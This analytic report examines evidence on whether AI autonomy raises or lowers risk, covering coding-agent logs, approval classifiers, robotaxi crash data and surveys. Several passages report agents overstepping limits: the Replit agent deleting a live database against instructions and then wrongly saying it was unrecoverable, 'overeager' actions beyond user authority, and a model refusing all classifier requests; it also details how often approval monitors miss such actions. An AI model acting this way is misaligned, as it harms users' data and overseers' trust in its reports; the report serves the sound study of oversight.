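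Tasks took 19% longer when the developers were allowed to use AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. Before starting, they had predicted that AI would cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut it by 20%.

The slowdown is out of date because the tools have improved greatly, but the gap between what developers believed and what was measured is still a reason to distrust self-reported gains. Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its own engineers and researchers, who estimated on average that AI made them 50% more productive. It acknowledged METR's finding, but said its staff avoid delegating the kinds of work that had slowed METR's developers, such as tasks in large codebases that depend on unwritten knowledge. That may be true, but a survey can't show whether it is.

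METR began a larger trial in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks, and reported the results in *We Are Changing Our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (2026). For the ten developers who had also taken part in the first trial, AI now appeared to shorten tasks by 18% (interval from 38% shorter to 9% longer). For the 47 new developers, the estimated reduction was 4% (interval from 15% shorter to 9% longer).

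METR did not trust these estimates, because developers had become unwilling to work without AI. Some declined to join, and between 30% and 50% of those who joined said they had held back some tasks they didn't want to risk having to do without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which may have changed who took part. Developers who ran several agents at once also found it hard to say how long each task had taken.

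Holding tasks back from a trial probably makes AI look less useful than it is. In an invented example, a developer has ten tasks that each take an hour by hand. AI halves the time for five of them and makes no difference to the rest, so it saves 25% overall. If she keeps three of the five suitable tasks out of the trial, the measured saving on the other seven is only 14%. METR therefore thought AI was probably speeding developers up more than in early 2025, but considered its data weak evidence of how much.

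### Experiments when people won't give up AI

One alternative is to do without a control group. *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026), a METR note, divides the estimated time a task would have taken without AI by the estimated time it took with AI. This method doesn't require anyone to give up AI, but it also means that the time without AI is never observed. The ratio can also count savings on work that would never have been done without AI. Anthropic's staff estimated that such work made up 27% of what they did with Claude.

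Another option is to recruit people who have not yet adopted the tool and offer it to some at random. Anthropic's *Can coding agents accelerate social science?* (2026) reports such an experiment with researchers, 400 of whom received two months of free access to Claude Code. Over six months, those 400 started 14% more empirical projects than the control group but did not submit or post more papers.

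Anthropic also followed about 250 researchers who had chosen to adopt coding agents. They did produce more research than people who hadn't, but this may be because productive researchers adopt new tools sooner.

The missing papers are only weak evidence that agents don't help, though. Six months is short for a social science paper. The control group could also use AI, and 35% used it for analysis and 25% for data cleaning, compared with 42% and 34% of those given free access. If the offer worked only by getting more people to use AI, and added about ten users per hundred researchers, the effect on each additional user could be ten times the average difference between the groups. The trial could therefore have missed a large benefit to those users because the average difference was too small to detect.

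### Rare harm in short trials

The largest gain in speed in these trials came from a policy that gave people less to read. Analysts who read everything with the agent's help were not clearly faster. People with an agent made fewer errors where it was right and more where it was wrong, so the net effect depends on how often it is wrong and how much harm each kind of mistake does. Experiments of this size can hardly provide the data needed to estimate that harm.

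If an agent causes serious harm once in 10,000 tasks, a trial with 246 tasks, like METR's first, would have about a 2% chance of including such an event, and one with 800 tasks would have about an 8% chance. Recruiting more people reduces the uncertainty about this risk only slowly. Even if all 1,053 testers in a trial of approval methods for coding agents had finished without serious harm, the rule of three would put the upper limit on the risk at about one in 350 per tester.

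Seeded errors partly solve this problem, since 56 were enough to show that analysts who saw the agent's verdict missed far more. But Bono made the false "harmless" verdicts from ten emails and the false "malicious" ones from five. The trial therefore tested many analysts on a few mistakes, and another email might have fooled nearly all of them or none. More analysts would have narrowed the confidence intervals without adding new kinds of attack.

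The sessions were also short. Bono's analysts worked for less than an hour on average, and they knew from the notice that about one in 20 "harmless" verdicts was wrong. A reviewer who has approved thousands of correct actions over several months may have developed the approval fatigue that Mitchell and colleagues describe, and may catch far fewer mistakes. A trial can estimate what share of mistakes reviewers catch, but estimating how often agents take dangerous actions requires data from systems in use.

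## Records from systems in use

Companies' logs cover far more activity than any trial. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed millions of interactions between people and agents. But the oversight policies in these records were not assigned at random, so differences between tasks or users can look like effects of autonomy.

### How people supervise Claude Code

Anthropic timed each "turn" in Claude Code, which runs from when the agent starts work until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. The median turn lasts about 45 seconds and has hardly changed, but the longest turns have grown. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in 1,000 exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45. It then fell to about 42 minutes while the number of users doubled.

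The rise was smooth, with no jumps when new models came out. Anthropic infers that better models were not the only cause and that users were also learning to trust the agent. It acknowledges that more ambitious tasks could have the same effect.

Users also approve fewer individual actions as they gain experience. People with fewer than 50 sessions let all of the agent's actions through automatically in about 20% of sessions, while people with 750 sessions do so in over 40%. Experienced users interrupt the agent more often, in around 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic attributes these changes to experienced users moving from approving each step (a gate, in Baum and Laux's terms) to watching the agent and stepping in when something goes wrong (a switch).

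That may be right, but the interruptions don't show that users catch dangerous actions. Someone who is asked to approve every action can refuse at the prompt, so she seldom needs to interrupt. If she turns the prompts off, she will probably interrupt more often, even if she pays less attention. Claude also sorted the reasons for 500,000 interruptions. The most common, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or a correction. Another 17% came from users who found the agent slow, stuck or excessive, and 7% from users who already had enough help to carry on alone.

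People who reach 750 sessions are also unusual. The data cover accounts opened after 19 September 2025, so these users must have averaged about five sessions a day. Some may have preferred automatic approval from the start. To separate learning from this initial preference, Anthropic would have to follow the same people from their first session to their 750th.

*SWE-chat* (2026), a study of coding sessions from outside Anthropic, found similarly long runs, with a 99.9th percentile of 55 minutes. Users interrupted Claude Code in 3.5% to 5.2% of turns, depending on how they worked, and the agent stopped to ask for clarification in about 3%, whereas Anthropic had found that the agent asked more often than users interrupted. The two studies had different users, which may explain the disagreement. *SWE-chat* also counted corrections that users sent after a turn had finished. These were more common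 than interruptions, so an interruption rate leaves out much of what supervisors do.

More recent figures suggest that users on "manual approval" often don't check every action. According to QbitAI's *Claude Code倒计时5天默认自动模式，多花的钱A社自己掏*, Anthropic found that 25% of interactive sessions start with permission prompts switched off. By June 2026, about half of active command-line users had written rules that approve certain shell commands in advance. A study that assumed that everyone without automatic approval checks every action would misclassify many of them.

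### Actions scored by Claude

Claude Code is a single product used mostly for software development, so Anthropic also sampled 998,481 tool calls that customers' agents made through its public API. The API lets other companies' software use Anthropic's models. Claude rated the risk and autonomy of each call from 1 to 10. About 80% of the calls came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions, and 73% appeared to involve a person in some way. About 8,000 calls (0.8%) appeared to take irreversible actions, such as emailing a customer.

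Claude made these judgements from the context of each call, and privacy rules prevented Anthropic's staff from inspecting the underlying data. Where staff could check, they found that Claude sometimes reported human involvement when there was none, so Anthropic treats its figures for involvement as upper limits. But a customer may also review an agent's work later, and the data Anthropic receives would not include that review.

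The 0.8% is sensitive to small scoring errors. If Claude mislabelled one reversible action in 200 as irreversible, more than half of its "irreversible" labels would be wrong. It could also miss irreversible actions, because a Claude model had chosen the actions it was scoring and the two may share blind spots.

Even perfectly accurate scores would measure hazard rather than risk, because Anthropic's scale leaves out how likely an action is to go wrong. The group of actions with the highest average risk score, 6.0, involved planting hidden code to steal access keys, and Anthropic believes many of these were security tests. The study also can't connect individual calls into sequences, so it misses harm that builds up over many steps. It is good evidence of what people let agents do, but it doesn't count the harm that resulted.

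### More success with fewer interventions

Anthropic's data on its own staff come closest to supporting the claim that autonomy can rise while risk falls. From August to December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, while human interventions fell from an average of 5.4 to 3.3 per session.

A better model alone could have produced both changes, by succeeding more often and making fewer mistakes for people to correct. Staff may also have learned to write clearer instructions, and the product around the model changed. Claude judged which tasks were hardest and which sessions had succeeded, so some of the improvement could reflect a change in its judgements. Success also doesn't rule out harm, because an agent can complete a task and delete something important in the process.

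Anthropic's later *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. A typical instruction from a novice led to about five actions, and one from an expert led to about twelve. Novices' sessions reached "verified success", which requires evidence such as passing tests, 15% of the time, compared with 28% to 33% for users rated intermediate or above. Autonomy and success therefore rise together in these data, but the user's expertise might cause both.

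Anthropic adjusted the success rates for the kind of work, its estimated value, the month, the subject and whether the user worked in software, so those factors are unlikely to explain the gap. However, Claude rated users' expertise from the same transcripts, partly by whether the user corrected Claude or Claude corrected the user, so a session that went badly could make its user look like a novice.

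In September 2026, Anthropic published *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, in which it began reporting how well it oversees its own agents and said it planned to let outside evaluators monitor such measures. These measures are more relevant than run length, but they won't isolate the effect of an oversight policy unless the company also varies the policy.

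### How selection can reverse a comparison

Suppose a company records 1,000 tasks done by supervised agents and 1,000 done by autonomous ones, and that it gave most of the hard tasks to the supervised agents.

| | Supervised agents | Autonomous agents |
|---|---|---|
| Easy tasks with harm | 2 of 200 (1%) | 18 of 900 (2%) |
| Hard tasks with harm | 80 of 800 (10%) | 12 of 100 (12%) |
| All tasks with harm | 82 of 1,000 (8.2%) | 30 of 1,000 (3.0%) |

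The autonomous agents look much safer overall, although they did worse on both easy and hard tasks, a pattern called Simpson's paradox. If each group had done equal numbers of easy and hard tasks, the harm rate would have been 5.5% with supervision and 7% without it.

A sensible company will produce data like these, because it removes supervision first where little can go wrong. Selection can also make autonomy look worse than it is. In Anthropic's API data, 87% of calls on the simplest tasks had some human involvement, compared with 67% on complex ones, because approving every step of a long task is impractical. If complex tasks are also riskier, a simple comparison would wrongly attribute some of their risk to autonomy.

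### Three ways to adjust for selection

**Matching** compares each autonomous task with a supervised task that has the same recorded characteristics, such as difficulty, the user's experience and the permissions the agent holds. In the example, comparing easy tasks with easy ones and hard with hard removes the reversal. Matching assumes that the records include everything that affects both the choice of supervision and the chance of harm. If developers switch off approval only when they have a recent backup, and the log doesn't record backups, the matched comparison will still be biased in favour of autonomy. Matching also needs tasks of each kind in both groups. If a company never lets agents make payments unsupervised, matching can't show what would happen if it did.

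**A before-and-after comparison** follows the same team through a change of policy. This controls for stable differences between teams, but it assumes that nothing else relevant changed during that period. That is hard to believe for coding agents. The share of Anthropic's sessions spent fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19% in seven months, so a team's later work might differ a lot from its earlier work.

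*Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026) reports that total commits, or saved sets of changes, rose fivefold in four projects that adopted the coding agent OpenHands, from 151 in the period before adoption to 752 after it. One project's commits rose 103-fold at adoption, which suggests that it had been nearly inactive. People may adopt an agent because they are about to start a burst of work. The study states that its before-and-after tables should not be treated as estimates of the agents' effect.

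**Difference-in-differences** adds a comparison group that did not change its policy. Suppose two teams receive the same new model. Team A also stops approving individual actions in April, and its harmful actions fall from 8 to 5 per 1,000 tasks. Team B keeps approving every action, and its rate falls from 9 to 5. Team A's rate fell by 3 and team B's by 4, so removing approval added an estimated one harmful action per 1,000 tasks. Comparing only team A's rates before and after would have suggested that the change prevented three.

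This method allows the teams to start at different levels. It assumes "parallel trends", meaning that without the new policy, team A's rate would have changed by the same amount as team B's. The assumption would fail if team A had also introduced better tests in April. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (2025) makes the same assumption when it compares projects that adopted the AI code editor Cursor with similar projects that did not.

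Agarwal, He and Vasilescu (2026), in *AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?*, used difference-in-differences to compare 401 projects whose first visible AI tool was a coding agent with 606 similar projects matched to them. Adoption raised monthly commits by an estimated 36% and a measure of the code's complexity by 35%. In another 117 projects, which had already used AI code editors, commits barely changed but complexity rose by 43%.

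Researchers can partly check the parallel-trends assumption by looking for differences before the change. In those 117 projects, complexity was already significantly elevated two months before adoption. Agarwal and colleagues call such early differences "concerning", though they found no sustained trend. *A Few Pages of Markdown* (2026) divided the adopting projects by whether they stored written instructions for AI tools alongside their code. The projects with instructions were much more popular and active. Difference-in-differences removes the effect of such differences if they stay constant, but not the effect of engineering practices that change when a project adopts an agent.

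These studies estimate the effect of adopting an agent, not of supervising it less. A company could use the same methods to study supervision if it changed its teams' approval settings at different times and logged the date of every change.

### Autosteer and the missing miles

Road vehicles have the longest public record of machines taking over a dangerous task from people. These vehicles fall into two groups that need separate evidence. In a driver-supervised car (Level 2 on the industry's scale), the software can steer and brake, but the driver must stay alert and ready to take over at any time. A Level 4 car drives itself without supervision under certain conditions.

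In January 2017 the US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), reported that Tesla's crash rate had fallen by almost 40% after the company installed Autosteer, which keeps a car in its lane while the driver supervises. Crashes in which an airbag deployed fell from 1.3 to 0.8 per million miles. The 40% figure was early and influential, and Tesla cited it as evidence of safety.

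Quality Control Systems, a small research firm, sued to obtain the data and published its re-analysis in 2019. For many cars, some of the miles driven before installation were missing. The regulator's calculation left out those miles but still counted the crashes, which inflated the pre-installation crash rate. For example, 12 crashes in 12 million miles is 1.0 per million, but if 3 million of those miles are missing, the calculated rate rises to 1.3. In the 5,714 cars with complete mileage, the crash rate was 59% higher after installation than before.

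That doesn't prove that Autosteer caused crashes, because those cars were a small and possibly unrepresentative part of a fleet of about 44,000. Both analyses also compared crash rates before and after Autosteer was installed, without accounting for whether the driver was using it. The re-analysis shows that the 40% reduction had no sound basis, but it doesn't establish the true effect.

### Waymo's driverless cars

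The best current evidence on driverless cars comes from Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Alphabet. By the end of June 2026 its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Waymo compares its crash rates with those of people driving in the same areas:

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |
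| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |

The first row represents about three crashes, compared with the 58 expected at the human rate. Even with so few crashes, the 95% confidence interval for the reduction runs from about 85% to 99%, treating the human rate as exact. By crash type, the reduction was 96% for injury crashes between vehicles at intersections but only 48% for front-to-rear injury crashes.

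The human figures come from police reports in the counties where Waymo operates. They exclude freeways and give more weight to the areas where Waymo's cars drive most. Waymo raises the human rate for "any reported injury" to allow for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that people don't report to the police. Without that correction, the human rate would be about 2.6, and Waymo's would still be about 74% lower.

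The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a US research body funded by insurers, compared Waymo's cars with human drivers in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). The cars had 64 crashes serious enough for a person to report to the police in about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024. Their rate of such crashes was 68% below the human rate, and their rate of injury crashes was 81% below. The overall crash rate was 76% lower than the human one in Phoenix and 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was 4% higher, though the sample there was small.

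The institute's work also shows how much the definition of a crash matters. Companies reported 736 crashes on public roads with the automation engaged, but only 22% were serious enough to compare with police records. Counting all 736 would have made robotaxis look four to five times as dangerous as counting only those 22%. Waymo voluntarily discloses its driverless mileage, but other companies don't, so outsiders can't calculate those companies' crash rates.

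### Criticisms of the Waymo comparison

*We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers* (Zipper, 2026) collected objections from researchers. By then, Waymo's cars had driven about 127 million miles and been in two fatal crashes, though the company was not directly responsible for either. Matthew Raifman of the University of California, Berkeley, pointed out that this was a higher rate per mile than the US average of one death per 80 million miles.

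Two crashes are too few to support that comparison. At the average human rate, we would expect 1.6 deaths in 127 million miles, and two or more would occur almost half the time by chance. The comparison is also biased against Waymo, because the national figure counts each death once, however many vehicles were involved, while Waymo's count includes every death in a crash involving one of its cars. Raifman himself agrees that the mileage is too low for clear conclusions. Phil Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon, estimates that a clear comparison needs around 2 billion miles. Waymo's research director, Trent Victor, accepts that the company can't yet draw statistical conclusions about deaths alone.

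Henry Liu of the University of Michigan objects that Waymo has driven mostly on streets with speed limits of 35 miles an hour or less. Waymo largely addresses this by using human data that also excludes freeways, though this means the results may not hold there. They may not hold in winter either, since none of Waymo's current cities gets much snow, and the company can't adjust for the time of day.

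Koopman also notes that Waymo drives about half of its California miles without passengers. An empty car has no occupants to injure, which lowers the injury rate without making the driving better. This probably accounts for part of the reduction in injuries, but it can't explain the 93% reduction in crashes that injured pedestrians or the 86% reduction in those that injured cyclists.

Software updates are a harder problem. Koopman wants companies to "reset the odometer" after major ones, because a bad update could make the cars suddenly dangerous. Victor replies that Waymo tests every major update before release. The low crash rates span several years and many software versions, so they offer some reassurance that a typical update is safe, but less that the next one will be.

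Remote staff assist Waymo's driverless cars, so the crash rates reflect the cars and the staff together. Missy Cummings of George Mason University argues that safety figures mean little without information about what these staff do. Waymo points to an audit by the German company TÜV SÜD, which found that its remote assistance met industry standards, but outsiders can't tell from the audit how often staff prevent a crash.

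Others question which human drivers the cars are compared with. The average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. Changing Lanes' *Better Than Whom?* describes the standard Koopman prefers, a "careful and competent" driver who, for example, slows down near a chaotic school entrance. Waymo replies that nobody knows how many miles sober, attentive people drive, so it can't calculate their crash rate. It does compare its cars with a model of such a driver in its own tests.

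None of these objections is likely to overturn the finding that Waymo's cars injure people less often per mile than average drivers on similar streets. But Zipper adds that cheap and pleasant robotaxis could increase the total distance people travel. Total injuries would then fall by less than the rate per mile, or could rise.

The finding also doesn't show whether removing the safety driver raised or lowered risk, because Waymo compares its system with people driving alone rather than comparing the same cars with and without a safety driver. The institute counted 25 serious crashes with a safety driver on board, but Waymo's public mileage covers only driverless operation. Even with the missing mileage, a simple comparison could mislead, because companies tend to use safety drivers when they enter new areas or test new software.

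### Cars that a driver supervises

Tesla sells Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, which can drive on many roads while the owner watches and remains responsible. Tesla told Swedish regulators that cars using FSD travelled over seven times as far between collisions as the average US driver, according to Sina Tech's *特斯拉被指夸大FSD安全数据,欧盟审批遇阻* (2026), which summarises a Reuters investigation. Independent researchers considered the figures misleading, according to both that article and Stan's *Tesla gave European regulators misleading self-driving safety data* (2026).

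Reuters found two serious faults in Tesla's comparison of FSD with human drivers. Tesla counted crashes with FSD only if an airbag deployed, but compared them with a human rate that included less severe crashes. It also compared its new cars with a much older national fleet that lacks many modern safety features. Koopman similarly reports in *New Tesla FSD safety data* that the human baseline includes crashes in which a car needed towing but no airbag deployed, while Tesla leaves such crashes out of its own count.

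Some crashes with FSD may be missing from the data. In March 2026 NHTSA escalated an investigation into how FSD performs in glare, dust and other conditions that impair its cameras. Its *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) lists nine crashes, one of them fatal, and concludes that limitations in Tesla's data could have led to under-reporting. Two US senators wrote in a letter published by Senator Markey's office (2026) that Tesla has reportedly received no data from several fatal crashes. If the worst crashes are the least likely to be recorded, the data will make FSD look safer than it is.

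Tesla's *Article 39*, its safety case for European approval, compares collision rates under different types of control. Comparing Teslas with other Teslas would remove the difference between new and old cars. But drivers decide when to switch FSD on and can take over when the road gets difficult, so easy and hard miles may be divided between FSD and human driving as unevenly as the tasks in the earlier example. An analyst would at least have to match trips by road, weather and time of day, and count a crash shortly after a takeover as a crash with FSD.

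A fair comparison would still measure the driver and the software together. If supervised cars rarely crash, the software may be good, or drivers may be catching its mistakes. The insurers' institute warns that supervising a car is monotonous and that many drivers trust the technology too much. Readers therefore can't tell from Waymo's low crash rate whether a Tesla owner can safely stop watching the road, or from crashes with FSD whether Waymo's cars need a driver.

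### What incident reports can show

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was building an application with a coding agent from Replit. The agent deleted his live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives, although he had told it to make no further changes. It then told him, incorrectly, that he could not restore the data. Replit's chief executive apologised and announced that the company would automatically separate test databases from live ones.

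A single case like this can prove that a failure is possible and identify a missing safeguard. Here, Lemkin's instruction did not remove the agent's permission to delete the database. The case also shows that a user should not rely on an agent's account of whether damage is reversible.

The Replit incident is not enough to estimate how often the company's agent deletes databases. Nobody published the number of sessions in which the agent had similar access, and people whose databases survived had no reason to post about it. The incident also doesn't show that an approval prompt would have helped, since a tired user might have approved the deletion.

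Investigators can also blame the wrong part of a system. Wang and colleagues searched the raw logs of 58 failed runs by one team of agents. In 26 of them, a model provider's content filter had stopped the agent in charge, and the harness then issued a final answer that no agent had written. The original labellers had mostly blamed other agents. Someone who relied on those labels might retrain or replace an agent when the fault was in the harness.

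Incident reports are most useful for finding harms that a chosen rate leaves out. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, many Waymo cars stopped and blocked major intersections. A stopped car may not add to the crash rate, but it can delay an ambulance. The blackout was also a real case of many copies of the same system failing at once.

### What surveys of deployers can show

Surveys can reveal which oversight policies organisations use, even when researchers can't obtain their logs. Melissa Pan and colleagues surveyed 306 practitioners in 2025 for *Measuring Agents in Production*. They found that most agents in use were simple and closely supervised, with 68% carrying out at most ten steps before a person had to intervene. Agents have improved much since then, so the figure is probably out of date. It also can't show whether the close supervision prevented harm or merely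 reflected caution.

A more recent survey suggests that companies have become more cautious. *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (Plumb, 2026) reports on VentureBeat's monthly survey of business technology staff. In August 2026, 32% of respondents whose organisations use autonomous agents said that they already let agents make some changes to live systems without human review, and another 24% were preparing to within a year. The combined share was 56%, down from 75% in July.

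The August survey had 140 respondents, about 118 of them at organisations with autonomous agents. Allowing for sampling error alone, the true figure behind the 56% could be between about 47% and 65%. Each month's respondents were also a separate group of volunteers, which is a bigger concern. More of August's group had the final say on AI purchases (53%, compared with 44% in July). This difference probably doesn't explain the fall, because the share also fell among those people alone, from 88% to 61%, but the two groups may have differed in other ways. Even if confidence did fall, that would not show that agents had become more dangerous.

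The same survey found that 61% of respondents whose organisations test AI systems before release had seen at least one system pass the tests and then fail in front of customers within the past year. This is a good reason not to treat passing a test as proof of safety, but the 61% isn't a failure rate, because it also depends on how many runs each company does. If every company's agents failed on average once in 100,000 runs, a company with 10,000 runs a year would have about a 10% chance of seeing a failure, while one with a million runs would almost certainly see several.

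## Automated approval compared with human approval in coding agents

Coding agents are the clearest current example of the claim that autonomy can rise while risk falls. Anthropic and OpenAI both let a second AI model make most of the approval decisions that users once made, and both have published figures on how well it does. Anthropic introduced its version, auto mode, as an option in March 2026. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), auto mode has been the default for interactive sessions on every plan since version 2.1.283.

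### What replaces the click

Under manual approval, Claude Code waits for the user to allow or refuse a command before running it. In auto mode, a classifier decides instead. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes two stages. A fast filter, instructed to err towards blocking, checks each action it receives. If it flags one, the model reconsiders the action, reasoning step by step before deciding. The classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't persuade it to approve an action.

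A blocked agent receives the reason for the block and looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in one session, it must stop and ask the user. A false alarm therefore usually just makes the agent retry and does not turn a right decision into a wrong one.

In auto mode, the user still describes the task, can add rules about what to trust and what to block, and can interrupt the agent or review its code at the end. According to Anthropic's product documentation, a few actions, such as deleting critical directories, still require the user's approval. In Baum and Laux's terms, the classifier takes over the gate and the user keeps the switch. But the switch only helps if someone is watching, and Anthropic promotes auto mode partly as a way to leave an agent running for hours. It also advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

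### How closely people read approval prompts

Both companies justify the change by citing approval fatigue. Anthropic reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts, but this is weak evidence of fatigue because most commands are safe. The same users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, which is stronger evidence, although people may reject a plan because they prefer another approach.

*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026), a study from outside the companies, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who said they carefully review most or all of the code, 61% also said they often approve at least one type of action without looking closely. Developers who had heard of security or privacy incidents did this more often than those who hadn't, perhaps because they use agents more.

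*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents harming users' files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105. Automatic approval of everything played a part in 80 of these. Prompts that didn't show what the command would do, and so could be impossible to judge, played a part in 31. Someone who tires of prompts may therefore start approving everything automatically, so the realistic alternative to auto mode is sometimes no check at all, which is worse than careless clicking.

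### The March 2026 figures

Anthropic tested the classifier on 10,000 actions from its own employees' sessions, and it wrongly blocked 0.4% of them, or about 40. Anthropic then tested it on 52 real "overeager" actions, in which the agent had gone beyond what the user authorised while trying to help. The classifier missed 17% of these, or about nine. Because the sample is small, the 95% confidence interval is wide, from about 9% to 30%.

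The fast filter alone missed only 6.6% of the overeager actions but would have blocked 8.5% of the harmless ones. Anthropic accepted more misses to get far fewer interruptions.

The true miss rate could be higher than 17%. An action entered the test set only if an employee refused it or someone flagged it later, so the set leaves out dangerous actions that nobody noticed. Anthropic also used the set to tune the filter and to decide what information the classifier should see, which tends to lower the measured miss rate.

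At launch, Anthropic compared auto mode mainly with having no checks. In its announcement, *Auto mode for Claude Code*, it promised less risk than skipping all permissions. Anthropic wrote that switching to auto mode is "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully approves every action.

### The trial with 1,053 testers

By August, the classifier was being compared with an average user. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor, and they knew only that they were taking part in a coding study. They worked in an environment set up for the study, not on their own projects. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The command never ran, even if the tester approved it. The classifier then judged the same commands.

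The testers caught 13.6% of the commands, and the classifier caught 89%. Anthropic also reports how often the two disagreed, which is enough to reconstruct the full table.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers caught 15% of the commands that the classifier blocked but only 5% of those it missed, so the commands that the classifier missed were also harder for the testers to catch. Having the testers approve every action as well would have added a great many prompts and reduced the misses only from 116 to 110.

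Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's performance stayed flat. Fatigue may explain this decline, although Anthropic doesn't say whether it randomized when the command appeared. But fatigue can't be the main reason the testers did poorly, because they missed about 83% of the commands even early in a session.

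The trial's participants may have been careless because they had nothing to lose. A developer whose own database is at stake might read more closely, and her catch rate could be several times higher than 13.6%, but it would have to exceed 89% to beat the classifier on commands like these. The trial is therefore strong evidence that approving commands out of habit is a poor safeguard, even if the exact figure doesn't apply to real projects.

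The trial is weaker evidence about the classifier. In most of the misses Anthropic examined in March, the classifier had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. It would probably seldom make that mistake with a clearly dangerous command planted from outside. Anthropic also doesn't state how many different commands it used, so the 89% may rest on far fewer than 1,053 independent tests. Nor does it give either side's false alarm rate in the trial.

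### An independent stress test

*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested auto mode in April on 128 requests for routine operations work, such as cancelling old computing jobs or restarting services. Many of the requests were deliberately vague. A user might ask the agent to cancel the stale jobs for a range of tickets when some of those jobs belonged to colleagues. A fixed rule determined which jobs the agent was allowed to touch.

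The agent attempted 253 actions that changed something, and 142 of them affected something outside the user's authority. Auto mode allowed 115 of the 142, a miss rate of 81% (interval 74% to 87%). It also blocked 22 of the 111 acceptable actions.

Auto mode allows some kinds of action without running the classifier, and these made up 93 of the 253. They account for only 11 of the 64 percentage points between this result and Anthropic's 17%, because the classifier also missed 64 of 91 (70%) among the actions it checked.

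The choice of tasks probably matters more. Ji and colleagues deliberately put permitted and forbidden targets close together, and they say their result reflects a different workload and does not contradict Anthropic's figure. Suppose the classifier misses 11% of clear-cut dangerous actions and 70% of ambiguous ones. If one dangerous action in ten is ambiguous, it misses 17% overall. If half are, it misses 41%. The 17% matches Anthropic's March figure only by coincidence, but the same classifier could easily produce both results.

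Vague requests also make agents attempt more dangerous actions. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested five combinations of agent and model, with confirmation switched off, on a wider range of operations tasks, most of them underspecified. In 56% to 68% of the runs where the agent acted, depending on the combination, it hit the wrong target or went too far.

### Whose rules did the classifier miss?

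Anthropic appears not to have replied publicly to the stress test, but other researchers have tested later versions. In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran the same 128 requests in November. Claude Code's classifier missed 13 of the 24 out-of-scope actions it checked (54%), and the reviewer in OpenAI's Codex missed 78 of 84 (93%).

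The retest doesn't establish that Anthropic's classifier has improved. The interval around its 54% miss rate runs from about 35% to 72%, and when Yang and colleagues submitted the same 24 actions twice more, the classifier missed 10 and then 16. The change in the agent is clearer. In April, 91 out-of-scope actions reached the classifier and 64 got through. In November, with a newer model as the agent, 24 reached it and 13 got through. The two studies didn't set up the tasks identically, but the better agent seems to have prevented more unauthorised actions than any change in the classifier.

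Yang and colleagues also examined why the approvers failed. Across the three products they tested, 132 of the 143 out-of-scope actions broke a rule that appeared neither in the user's request nor in anything the agent had read. No approver could have known, for instance, that the user meant only her own files. The researchers then added a sentence to each request stating which environment, owner and component the agent could touch. The miss rate of Claude Code's classifier fell from 67% to 8%, and its false alarm rate fell from 42% to 2%. When the agents repeated the full tasks with these sentences, they proposed no out-of-scope actions in 384 runs.

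By Anthropic's own standard, many of the misses in the stress test were real failures and not the user's fault. Anthropic instructs the classifier to treat whatever the agent chooses for itself as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. For example, the classifier should block an agent that is told "cancel my job" and picks the job with the closest name.

The user also knows which jobs are hers, so she might spot the mistake at once if she read the prompt. The August trial couldn't show this advantage, and neither stress test included people, so nobody knows how often she would spot it. Writing the limits down beforehand may be a better use of her attention than approving each action. However, the added sentences came from the benchmark's answer key and were always complete, while real users will forget things.

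A stronger model is not an easy substitute for Claude Code's classifier. When Yang and colleagues switched to Claude Opus 5.5, misses fell from 10 of 24 to one. But Opus refused all 197 requests for a second-stage decision, and the product treats a missing answer as a block. Wrong blocks on another set of 224 acceptable actions rose from 23 to 134.

### OpenAI's Auto-review

Codex works inside a sandbox, a restricted environment where most actions need no approval. Auto-review handles requests to act outside it. OpenAI's *Auto-review* documentation calls this "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant", because the sandbox's limits stay the same and only the approver changes.

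Trębacz and colleagues reported in April 2026 that sessions stop for human approval about 200 times less often with automated approval than in manual mode. They illustrate this with 10,000 actions from use inside OpenAI. Of these, 720 needed approval and would each have interrupted the user in manual mode. The automated reviewer allowed 713 and refused seven. After the refusals, the agent found a safer route in four cases and asked the user in three.

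The number of interruptions fell 240-fold, but the time spent on decisions may fall by much less. If each manual prompt delayed the agent by 30 seconds and each automated review took five, the 720 approvals would take six hours by hand and about one hour automatically, a six-fold reduction in delay. The saving would be much larger if the user were away and the agent had to wait for them to return.

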